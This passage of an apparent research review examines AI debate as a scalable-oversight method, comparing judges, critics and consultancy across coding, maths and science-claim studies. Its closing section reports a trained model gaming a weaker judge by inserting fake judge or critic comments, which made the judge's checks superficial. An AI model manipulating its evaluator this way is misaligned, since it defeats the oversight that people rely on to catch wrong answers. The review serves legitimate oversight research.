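| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 20.3% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 23.6% | 22.4% |

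In the first three pairs, the critic made far fewer errors than the unaided judge, and debate reduced the judge's errors to about the critic's level. The gpt-oss critic made more errors than its unaided judge. In the last pair, the critic and the unaided judge made nearly the same number of errors.

In principle, a critic can be useful without being a better classifier than the judge. For example, a critic could object to every answer but give a genuine counterexample whenever the answer is wrong. Its verdicts would be worthless, but a judge who tested each counterexample would catch every mistake. The critic needs to be the better classifier only if the judge adopts its opinion, so it is important to know whether the successful judges checked the critic's claims or deferred to the critic.

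### Do the judges check?

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' explanations and record whether each judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code on an input. In the three successful pairs, Claude Opus found such work in at least 78% of the explanations for correct verdicts in every format. The gpt-oss judge did such work 67% of the time when it saw only the answer and 82% of the time after consultancy. With a critic, its rate fell to 16% when it saw only the critic's opening and 31% after a full debate. The Qwen3-4B judge's rate also fell, from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one.

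In a successful case, the task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a total of three, which is below the minimum of five, and rejected the program.

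In one of the gpt-oss failures, an even simpler check, tracing a few lines of code, would have exposed the program's error. The proposer's program prints 4 for the input *n* = 0, where the right answer is 1. The critic named that input and the right answer, although it wrongly said that the program prints 0. The judge drew up a table of test cases, wrongly claimed that the program has a special rule for *n* = 0, and approved it with 99% confidence.

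In this debate the critic had found a real flaw, so a lack of useful criticism wasn't the problem. But across all the debates, the gpt-oss critic had no advantage over the judge, and checking also fell. Both conditions fail in both unsuccessful pairs, so it's impossible to tell which failure matters more.

The June 2026 update by Elasky and colleagues weakens the second condition further. It meas ​ures the judge's recall, which is the share of answers deserving a given verdict that received it. For the larger Qwen pair, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss, it was 0.903 and 0.564. Some of each drop is unavoidable, because problems that fool a critic tend to be hard for the judge too. But the researchers concede that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

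That admission is hard to reconcile with the larger Qwen judge's near-perfect checking rate. The judge may do a calculation but let the critic decide what to calculate. The checking rates also come from a single AI reviewer, and no person had spot-checked its labels. A direct test would show the judge only the critic's "agree" or "disagree", without the reasons. If accuracy stayed the same, the judge would be using the critic's opinion rather than its arguments.

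### The same debates with a stronger judge

The May paper also contains one of the clearest tests of what happens when the judge improves. Elasky and colleagues took the programming debates written by Qwen3.5-122B and replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, keeping the answers and arguments the same. They also tried each judge with a simpler prompt that left out instructions such as to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to require a worked trace. The scores are macro-F1.

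| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Open consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 | 1.9 points |

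The gain shrank because the judge's score without the critic rose, while its score with the critic barely changed. The last gain in the table isn't statistically significant. The simpler prompt had a similar effect on the smaller judge, because the original instructions had made it too prone to find fault with correct answers. In one case it flagged a correct program for corrupting the end of a list, although the line just above prevented that.

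A ceiling effect alone doesn't explain why debate helped the larger judge less. With the original prompt, debate closed 45% of the gap between consultancy's score and a perfect score for the smaller judge, but 17% for the larger. With the simpler prompt, it closed 32% and 11%.

Adding the critic's opening to the bare answer still raised the larger judge's score by about five points under either prompt, a statistically significant gain, so the judge was not simply ignoring the critic and relying on its own knowledge. The best explanation seems to be that the critic's skill limits the judges' scores. The critic's own verdicts have a macro-F1 of about 0.86, and both judges end up just below that. A judge that can nearly match the critic on its own has little to gain from adopting the critic's opinion.

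Two things complicate this result. The stronger judge is the same model as the debaters, so using it also removes the capability gap between judge and debaters. And if some of the tests for the programming problems are wrong, they could limit every good judge to a similar score. Having the same two models judge a better critic would show whether this critic or the test set limits the score to 0.85.

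### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

Elasky and colleagues originally left competition mathematics out of the study because models in trial debates often reached the right final number through nonsensical steps. A critic could therefore expose bad reasoning without showing that the answer was wrong. In the June update, they added three sets of olympiad-style problems after correcting many of the answers in one set. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

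| Debater and judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

For gpt-oss, debate beats full consultancy by 6.4 points, and Elasky and colleagues count this pair as a success in mathematics. But the judge did slightly better, at 0.750, when it saw only the proposed answer than it did with debate, so whether debate helps depends on the baseline.

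Consultancy scored below the bare answer for all three pairs because the proposer's defence persuaded judges to accept wrong solutions. Much of debate's lead over consultancy in mathematics only makes up for this loss. For the larger Qwen pair, debate scored 15.5 points above consultancy but 4.9 above the bare answer. For the smallest judge, it scored 3.4 points above consultancy and 5 below the bare answer.

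Judging the answer alone also uses the fewest tokens. On the programming problems, a full debate with the larger Qwen pair used nearly three times as many. With the answer alone as the baseline, the three original successes remain, and in mathematics only the larger Qwen pair gains. That makes four successes in eight combinations of models and task, instead of the five that Elasky and colleagues count.

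### Objections to the measure and the roles

Julian Michael, who had worked on the earlier debates about stories, raised two objections in the comments on the post by Elasky and colleagues. The first concerned macro-F1, which favours a judge who divides its verdicts more evenly. Consultancy makes judges approve more answers, so a judge who guesses at random could appear better after debate just because it approves fewer.

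In his example, a random judge who approves half of the answers scores 0.5, and one who approves 90% scores 0.18. The gap is smaller with macro-F1. If half of the answers are correct, those judges would score 0.50 and about 0.40. A difference of about 10 points could still account for a large part of a 14-point gain.

Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what random judges would score at the observed approval rates. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge approved 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 0.01. They also used Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers approved plus the share of incorrect answers rejected, minus one. It is zero for a random judge at any approval rate. Debate's lead in J was significant in all five cases they count as successes.

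The raw accuracies that Michael asked for show the same direction but often a smaller size.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in accuracy over consultancy | Gain in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 10.8 points | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 10.9 points | 13.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.6 points | 14.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 2.5 points | 6.3 points |
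| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 5.0 points | 5.8 points |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers. All ten gains are statistically significant, so the reply answers the objection that the successes are an artefact of macro-F1. But the size of the benefit depends on the measure. The larger Qwen pair's gain in mathematics is 15.5 points in macro-F1 and 2.5 points in accuracy.

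Michael's second objection was that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary. He thought the procedure sounded like a "scaffolded grader" and that research on scalable oversight should test models that are trying to win. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they said they hoped to train models under both cooperative and adversarial rules.

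This objection limits what the study can show about debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it. When a critic is free to agree, its agreement is evidence that the answer is correct. Opus 4.5, for example, wrongly rejected many correct answers when it saw them without arguments, and the critic's opening made it 33 points more likely to accept a correct one. A critic that must always object gives no such signal, so the judge can't do well by copying it and has to examine the critic's objection. These experiments leave in doubt whether judges have that skill. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their test of the critic's advantage doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides.

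### What the rebuttals added

After the critic's opening, the proposer and critic exchanged two rounds of simultaneous speeches. Removing these speeches made no significant difference to macro-F1 in the three successful pairs of the May study. The judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of the questions. Rebuttals changed the Qwen3-4B judge's verdicts more often. On the programming problems, they moved 104 of its verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, with no overall improvement.

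The extra computation used by the critic doesn't explain why its opening helps. Elasky and colleagues ran a preliminary test with two consultants who each wrote and defended a separate answer. Adding the second consultant made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for Qwen3-4B. A critic's assessment of the first answer was more useful than a second consultant's defense of another answer.

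These results count against the theoretical hope that more rounds let the judge settle harder questions. A single critique produced all the measurable benefit, so the judge gained from having a second reader but not from the exchange. The single-round results of Kenton and colleagues and of Arnesen and colleagues suggest the same.

The evidence for a general limit is weaker. One counterexample is often enough to show a programming error, so there is little left to settle in a second round, and nobody had trained these debaters to use rebuttals. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) found that, when a judge's scores are used to select among many proposed answers, a rebuttal round led to better answers on programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles but worse ones on formal proofs. In training experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2026), a rebuttal helped a deliberately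 weakened judge but not the standard one.

### A judge floor or a missing critic advantage?

In the June update, Elasky and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a judge floor, which they call a capabilities threshold. The Qwen3-4B judge is the most likely to fall below it. It gained nothing from Qwen3.5-35B debaters in the May study or from the weaker Qwen3-8B in February.

The gpt-oss judge fits the threshold idea less well. On programming problems, it scored 0.792 when it saw only the answer, higher than the larger Qwen judge under either prompt. It may have failed to gain from debate because it was already better than its critic, not because it was too weak. In mathematics, the same judge did better after debate than after consultancy, so any threshold must depend on the task, as the June update acknowledges.

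Across tasks, a judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't show whether it is skilled enough to benefit. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles and had one of the largest gains, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and had none. A judge may need enough skill to follow and test an objection, which these solve rates don't measure.

Five pairs of models are too few to show which measure predicts whether debate helps. If debate succeeds with three pairs and fails with two, a measure unrelated to the outcome has a one-in-ten chance of ranking all three successes above both failures. Elasky and colleagues considered at least three measures: the judge's own ability, how much better the debater is at checking answers than at solving problems, and the critic's advantage over the judge. If none of these mattered and they were independent, there would still be about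 a 27% chance that at least one ranked the pairs this way. The mathematics results bring the number of combinations of models and task to eight, but they reuse three of the same pairs.

Both models in each pair also came from the same developer's family, so a weak judge usually had a weak critic. Mixing families would show whether the judge or the critic limited the gain. If Qwen3-4B still gained nothing from a critic as good as Qwen3.5-122B, the judge would be the likely bottleneck. If gpt-oss-20B gained from that same critic, its earlier failure would be mostly due to the weaker critic. A commenter suggested mixing families because related models may share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues expected that to be true and said they would run the experiment.

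## Experiments that record the judge's answer before and after the arguments

Asking the same judge the same question before and after a debate can show which answers the debate changed, unlike comparing judges who read debates with judges who didn't.

Recording the judge's answer before and after the arguments tests more directly whether the judge relies on its own knowledge, which an average can hide. Carro and colleagues told one model, GPT-5.2, to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic of each debate. Debate raised the model's accuracy by 13 points when the belief was true and lowered it by 11 points when the belief was false. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, which on its own would suggest that the model had ignored the arguments.

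### How before-and-after comparisons can mislead

Looking only at the judges who began wrong is misleading, because guesses can change without a debate. If those judges were all guessing between two options, guessing again would raise their accuracy from 0% to about 50%. This is regression to the mean, in which a group picked for an extreme first result tends to be closer to average the next time.

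*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often people change their answers without hearing an argument for the other side. Judges assessed claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. In about half of the consultancies, the consultant happened to defend the answer the judge had already given. In these consultancies, 19% of the judges who began wrong still switched to the right answer, and 10% of those who began right switched to the wrong one. A weak argument may have put some of them off, but the rest probably just wavered. In debates, the published figures imply that 45% of wrong answers became right and 15% of right answers became wrong. Debate therefore corrected far more mistakes than wavering would, while most of the switches from right to wrong might have happened without it.

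Choosing judges by their initial beliefs causes a related problem. A group recruited for holding a false belief may start with accuracy well below 50%, and that accuracy can rise simply because people begin to doubt the belief and guess. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the debate taught anyone the truth. Measuring the net gain across all judges helps, as does comparing it with the change among similar people who heard something other than a debate.

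Asking judges for an answer beforehand may also make them reluctant to change it, which would make judging from one's own knowledge look more common than it is when nobody asks first. Experimenters could measure this effect by asking only half of the judges beforehand, but in both of these studies every human judge answered before the arguments.

### People judging scientific claims

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded research into such flights and concluded they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with about 100 words per turn. The debaters had no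 hidden text to quote from.

Each human judge took part in only one session. The judge first chose between two general statements, such as "humans have developed supersonic aircraft" and "humans haven't developed supersonic aircraft". The researchers used these answers to balance the sample between true and false beliefs. The judge then picked one of the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and answered again.

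Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028 after a correction for the number of tests). Nineteen people went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in assigned consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen of them went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so they weren't ignoring the consultant. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 even though they were no more accurate.

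Regression to the mean probably accounts for part of debate's 16-point gain, because the 92 people's initial accuracy was unusually low. Two further samples read debates and answered again before discussing them with other judges. Their accuracy started at 52.0% and 50.5% and rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither gain was significant alone. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 answers changing from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Debate seems to have raised these people's accuracy by about 10 points rather than 16, and to have removed about 20% of their errors rather than 28%.

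It is less clear whether people learned the underlying facts. Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people about one claim before the debate and a different claim on the same topic afterwards. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, and the second figure wasn't significantly better than chance.

### Which model judges fit a ceiling effect

Before reading the arguments, model judges with no planted belief were far more accurate than people, probably because their training data included the relevant facts. The table compares five of these models with the 92 people in the main debate sample. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

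| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 | −43% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 | −11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 | −6% |
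| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 | 43% |

The results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are consistent with a ceiling effect. The two models gained only 5.6 and 3.0 points, much less than people did, but debate removed at least as large a share of their errors as of people's. Only GPT-5.2's gain is statistically significant (*p* = 0.044, compared with *p* = 0.16 for Gemini 3 Flash). Gemini 3 Flash had only 14 errors to correct, and these may come from as few as seven claims, because it judged nearly every claim twice, once with the arguments in each order.

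If debate had removed 28% of every model's errors, as it did for people, Claude Sonnet 4 would have gained about four points. It lost six instead (*p* = 0.068), and a ceiling effect can't turn a gain into a loss. GPT-4o's small loss is also hard to reconcile with the four-point gain expected under a ceiling effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is too uncertain to rule out the expected gain of about two points.

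The changed answers also show that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't ignoring the debates. It corrected 10 of its 16 mistakes, the highest rate in the table, but gave up 11 right answers. Claude Sonnet 4 came closer to judging from its own knowledge. It kept 23 of its 28 mistakes, but it also gave up about a tenth of its right answers, which a judge relying on its own knowledge wouldn't do. Some of the right answers it gave up may have been lucky guesses, so the rate at which debate misled it on things it knew (*h* in the simple model) could be lower than a tenth.

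Before the debate, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were within two points of one another in accuracy, yet debate helped only one of them. A judge's initial accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether debate helps it on this test. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the capability gap between judge and debaters is moderate, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters. But GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4 on these claims, Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate, and debate lowered neither model's accuracy.

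Alternatively, Claude Sonnet 4 may be easily swayed by Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same family. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so the debate format may not be the cause. Testing the same judges with debaters from another developer would help settle this.

The answer key may also affect the results. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. For example, they count it as true that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but that depends on what counts as an organ. Such items would affect the strongest judges' scores most, because those judges make few other errors.

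### Small models and the order of the arguments

Three small open models were less accurate after debate. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5 7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's fall was statistically significant. Its error rate nearly doubled, although it had more room to improve than any of the larger models.

Much of the damage to accuracy came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama scored 83.3% and 42.4%. Both models therefore chose whichever side came first about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect when Carro and colleagues tested it with planted beliefs.

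This fits a judge floor, a minimum ability a judge needs to benefit from debate, but the ability in question is judging debates rather than knowing the subject. Gemma answered nearly three-quarters of the questions correctly on its own. With the debate, it followed the order of the arguments, which was irrelevant, instead of using its own knowledge. It would have been much more accurate if it had relied on that knowledge alone.

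### Planted beliefs

Models rarely start out wrong on these claims without being instructed to, so Carro and colleagues told each judge to adopt a general belief, either true or false, such as that humans have never built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They also told it to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons.

| Judge | True belief, before and after debate | False belief, before and after debate |
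|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Every model improved when its planted belief was true, but this doesn't show whether debate moved the judge towards the truth or towards its existing belief, since the two were the same. When the planted belief was false, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards it, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth. Claude's shift isn't significant in this experiment, but judges with false beliefs also lost accuracy after debate in all seven experiments with panels of judges, which mostly used Claude. Among the small models, Qwen's accuracy fell from 44.7% to 13.5%.

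The judge can't have been relying only on its own knowledge, since a judge that ignored the arguments would have given the same answer before and after. The design of the debates may explain the change. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue for a general belief that matched its specific claim, so the debater with the false claim also argued that supersonic aircraft don't exist. A judge playing someone who believes this gets three rounds of arguments for keeping that belief. The instructions also conflicted somewhat, as the researchers acknowledge, because the model had to both keep to a perspective and revise it.

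After consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as judge fell from 92% to 75% when its belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when its belief was false. The single consultant was right half of the time, so it drew the judge's accuracy towards 50% in both cases. With two debaters, the judge could always side with the one it already agreed with, so debate protected its beliefs better than consultancy did, whether they were true or false.

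People with false general beliefs behaved differently, with their accuracy rising from 28% to 44% after debate across the three human samples. Some of that gain could come from people giving up a mistaken belief and guessing. But the corresponding group's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 34.4% in consultancy, so answering twice doesn't raise accuracy by itself. A model told to act like a believer may therefore be a poor substitute for a person who is actually mistaken.

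Voting also worked better for people. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority answer, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. For panels of three Claude judges with planted beliefs, voting led to a rise of only about three points, which wasn't significant. Copies of one model with the same false belief tend to make the same mistake, which voting can't correct.

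### Confident judges gain less

If debate helps stronger judges less because they rely on their own knowledge, it should help people most when they are unsure of their answer. In Carro and colleagues' human samples, people with lower initial confidence gained about four points more than people with higher confidence. The less confident group gained more wherever the researchers set the cutoff, but the difference was never statistically significant.

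The COVID-19 experiment provides better evidence. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, and had them judge 121 claims that could be checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants. It could cite reference sources, and the judges could question it. The researchers kept 448 sessions each of debate and assigned consultancy.

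They published the judges' final accuracy for three levels of initial confidence, and how often right and wrong answers changed. Those figures are enough to calculate how many debates there were at each level and how accurate the judges were at the start.

| Initial confidence | Debates | Before debate | After debate | Debate gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 60 | 56.7% | 76.7% | 20.0 points | 46% |
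| Moderate (40–70) | 159 | 56.0% | 66.7% | 10.7 points | 24% |
| Strong (70–100) | 229 | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.9 points | 3% |

A ceiling effect can't explain this pattern, because confident judges were still wrong 30% of the time and debate barely reduced that error rate. Wavering can't explain it either, because it has little effect on overall accuracy when judges start near 50%. Confident judges corrected a third of their mistakes, while unsure judges corrected 62%. Both groups switched away from about one in eight of their right answers. The main difference is therefore that confident judges kept more of their wrong answers, as own-knowledge judging predicts.

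However, confidence wasn't assigned at random. People may have felt surest about claims where the wrong answer is especially tempting, and those mistakes would be hard to correct for reasons other than confidence. All the verdicts came from the same 68 people, so a few stubborn participants could have a large influence on the results. Confidence is also only loosely related to competence, since the confident judges were just 13 points more accurate than the others at the start.

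Judges divided by belief instead of confidence show no such difference. Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% for people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics, removing 19% and 18% of their errors. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for the mainstream group, at 15.2 points against 4.7, but consultancy lowered that group's accuracy by about seven points and raised the sceptics' by five.

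The two groups differed most when a consultant argued against a correct answer. In that situation, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept the correct answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Sceptics may also be more sceptical of AI advisers. Whatever the reason, debate looks better for mainstream judges because consultants misled them more often.

Rahman and colleagues also tested model judges on the COVID-19 claims. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B 70.7%, about the same as people at 70.1%. When GPT-4o was given the background and beliefs of one of the human participants, it scored 78.5% if the debaters knew about this persona and 77.3% if they didn't. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a planted belief usually determined the model's first answer. They wrote the general beliefs to imply an answer to the specific question, whereas a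 person's view of vaccines in general implies little about a particular claim about cloth masks.

These scores for model judges were all recorded after the debate, so they don't show whether the debate helped. In Carro and colleagues' results, the same Qwen model started at 68.2% and lost nearly ten points, so its final score of 70.7% on other claims could follow either a gain or a loss.

### Answering alone when you know, and deferring when you don't

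People can also appear to supervise a model well without evaluating anything it tells them. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model or people working alone. The chats were open conversations, not debates, but researchers took the result as an encouraging sign for scalable oversight.

Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that, on questions from the academic test MMLU, people whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people whose final answer was wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

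Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and a model is right on 65% of questions, including 65% of those the person can't answer. If the person gives their own answer when they know it and the model's answer otherwise, they score 79%, which is 14 points better than the model, without checking any arguments. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy scores 97%, so the advantage shrinks to two points, and it disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

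Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on questions about long stories that people had only five minutes to look at. That supports their explanation, because few people could have known those answers in advance. But the evidence is only a correlation, and people may also send more messages about harder questions, which they and the model are both more likely to get wrong.

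They then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. Its 192 participants answered questions about medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. Each participant gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and answered again. A random half also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation, which makes the procedure similar to double consultancy.

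Participants' accuracy began at 55%. It rose to 73% if they had read both arguments and 69% if they hadn't, but the benefit of the arguments wasn't statistically significant. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%, so accepting its answers would have worked at least as well. On the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, though, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, but Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared open debate with open consultancy.

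### Beliefs that come from the model

A judge's belief before a debate may come from the model being supervised. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer up to 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, gave another estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

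Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. The research lists didn't help, as participants with them scored 73% and those without scored 74%. On the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, subject experts judged that only about 39% of the lists' suggestions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

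Ten other people did the research without AI help and also scored 73%, although ten is too few for a precise comparison. Reading the model's answer may therefore have shaped what people believed without making them more accurate. Someone who judges a debate after seeing which answer the model prefers could start with the same bias. Neither of the larger human debate experiments tested this, because the judges didn't know which side the debaters would have chosen.

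### Better-informed people

Carro and colleagues' human samples allow a rough comparison between people who knew something about a topic and people who were mistaken about it. Across the three samples combined, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 70.2% among people with a true general belief and from 28.0% to 44.1% among those with a false one. The better-informed group gained only a third as many percentage points, but it had fewer errors to correct. Debate removed 16% of its errors and 22% of the other group's, so most of the difference in points could be a ceiling effect. None of these people were experts, and some may have guessed the general belief correctly.

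Recchia and colleagues recorded whether participants had professional experience in medicine or law, or had ever learned an invented language. None of these predicted how much probability people gave to the right answer. But only 16 people had a medical background, ten had a legal one and three had learned an invented language. The researchers also looked for an advantage across all four subjects combined, so if doctors did better only on surgery questions, the other three subjects would have diluted the effect. They didn't test whether experienced people gained more or less from the model's help.

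None of these studies varied expertise at random. Rahman and colleagues recruited people by their beliefs, Carro and colleagues sorted people by theirs, and Recchia and colleagues recorded people's existing experience. People who differ in these ways may also differ in confidence, trust in AI or willingness to change their minds. An experiment could separate knowledge from those traits by teaching a random half of the judges about a topic, such as mirror molecules, before they read a debate on it. If the lesson made judges more accurate beforehand and debate then removed the same share of their errors as it did for the untaught judges, a ceiling effect could explain the smaller gain. If debate removed a smaller share, the likelier cause would be that knowing more makes people listen less.

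## Experiments that train the debaters or the judge

Most of the experiments so far had a judge decide a fixed set of debates once. Irving and colleagues meant debate for training, where each verdict adjusts the model to win more often. The model can therefore learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, for example by sounding confident if the judge tends to believe confident answers. Researchers call this reward hacking when the model's reward goes up while its work gets worse.

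A critic might be worth having even if it adds nothing at first. Suppose the judge can already spot every mistake an untrained model makes, so debate adds no accuracy. If the model then learns to hide mistakes from that judge, a critic that can still find them would keep the verdicts accurate. A critic that helped at first could also learn to mislead the judge. Measuring the benefit of debate only once, with untrained debaters, can't reveal either effect.

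In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues found some sign that training helps. In their experiment with hidden stories, the judge became more accurate as the debaters learned to win, but not as consultants learned to persuade. However, the researchers assigned the answer each debater had to defend, so training could improve the debaters' arguments but not their answers.

### Training a model against a weaker judge

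In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, and let it choose its own answers. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that score but soon passed it.

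In the debate version, one copy of the model writes a solution and another writes a critique. The judge then votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is right. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, its writer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Both copies reason privately before they write, and both learn from the results.

The main baseline leaves out the critic, so the judge sees only the solution. This setup is a trained form of open consultancy, because the model chooses the answer it defends. In a third version, a program checks the final answer against the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

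The critic raised the model's peak accuracy by about two points, which is 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. That percentage is imprecise because it divides one small difference by another. Based on the published margins of error, the critic raised the peak by between 0.7 and 3.5 points, or roughly 16% to 74% of a 4.7-point gap. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. There were four training runs with a critic, three with the judge alone and only one with the true answers.

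The larger difference was in how long the judge stayed reliable. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is one if every verdict is right and zero if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.69. If the model then learns to write more convincingly, the judge might approve 68 right solutions and 24 wrong ones. The coefficient would fall to 0.29, even though approvals, and so the model's reward, would rise from 69 to 92.

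Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while the judge's reliability fell steadily, and the model's accuracy declined after its peak. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two extra points. Developers most need an AI judge on tasks where they don't have the true answers. On those tasks they can't see when accuracy peaks, so they would probably train a model past its best point. Comparing the two peaks therefore makes training with the judge alone look better than it would be in practice.

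The result also bears on Fabien Roger's case for open consultancy, which depends on right answers being easier to argue for than wrong ones. That seems to have been true early in training, when the model's accuracy was rising, but the model later learned to make wrong answers convincing too.

### How the model fooled the judge

Without a critic, the model began adding comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became superficial.

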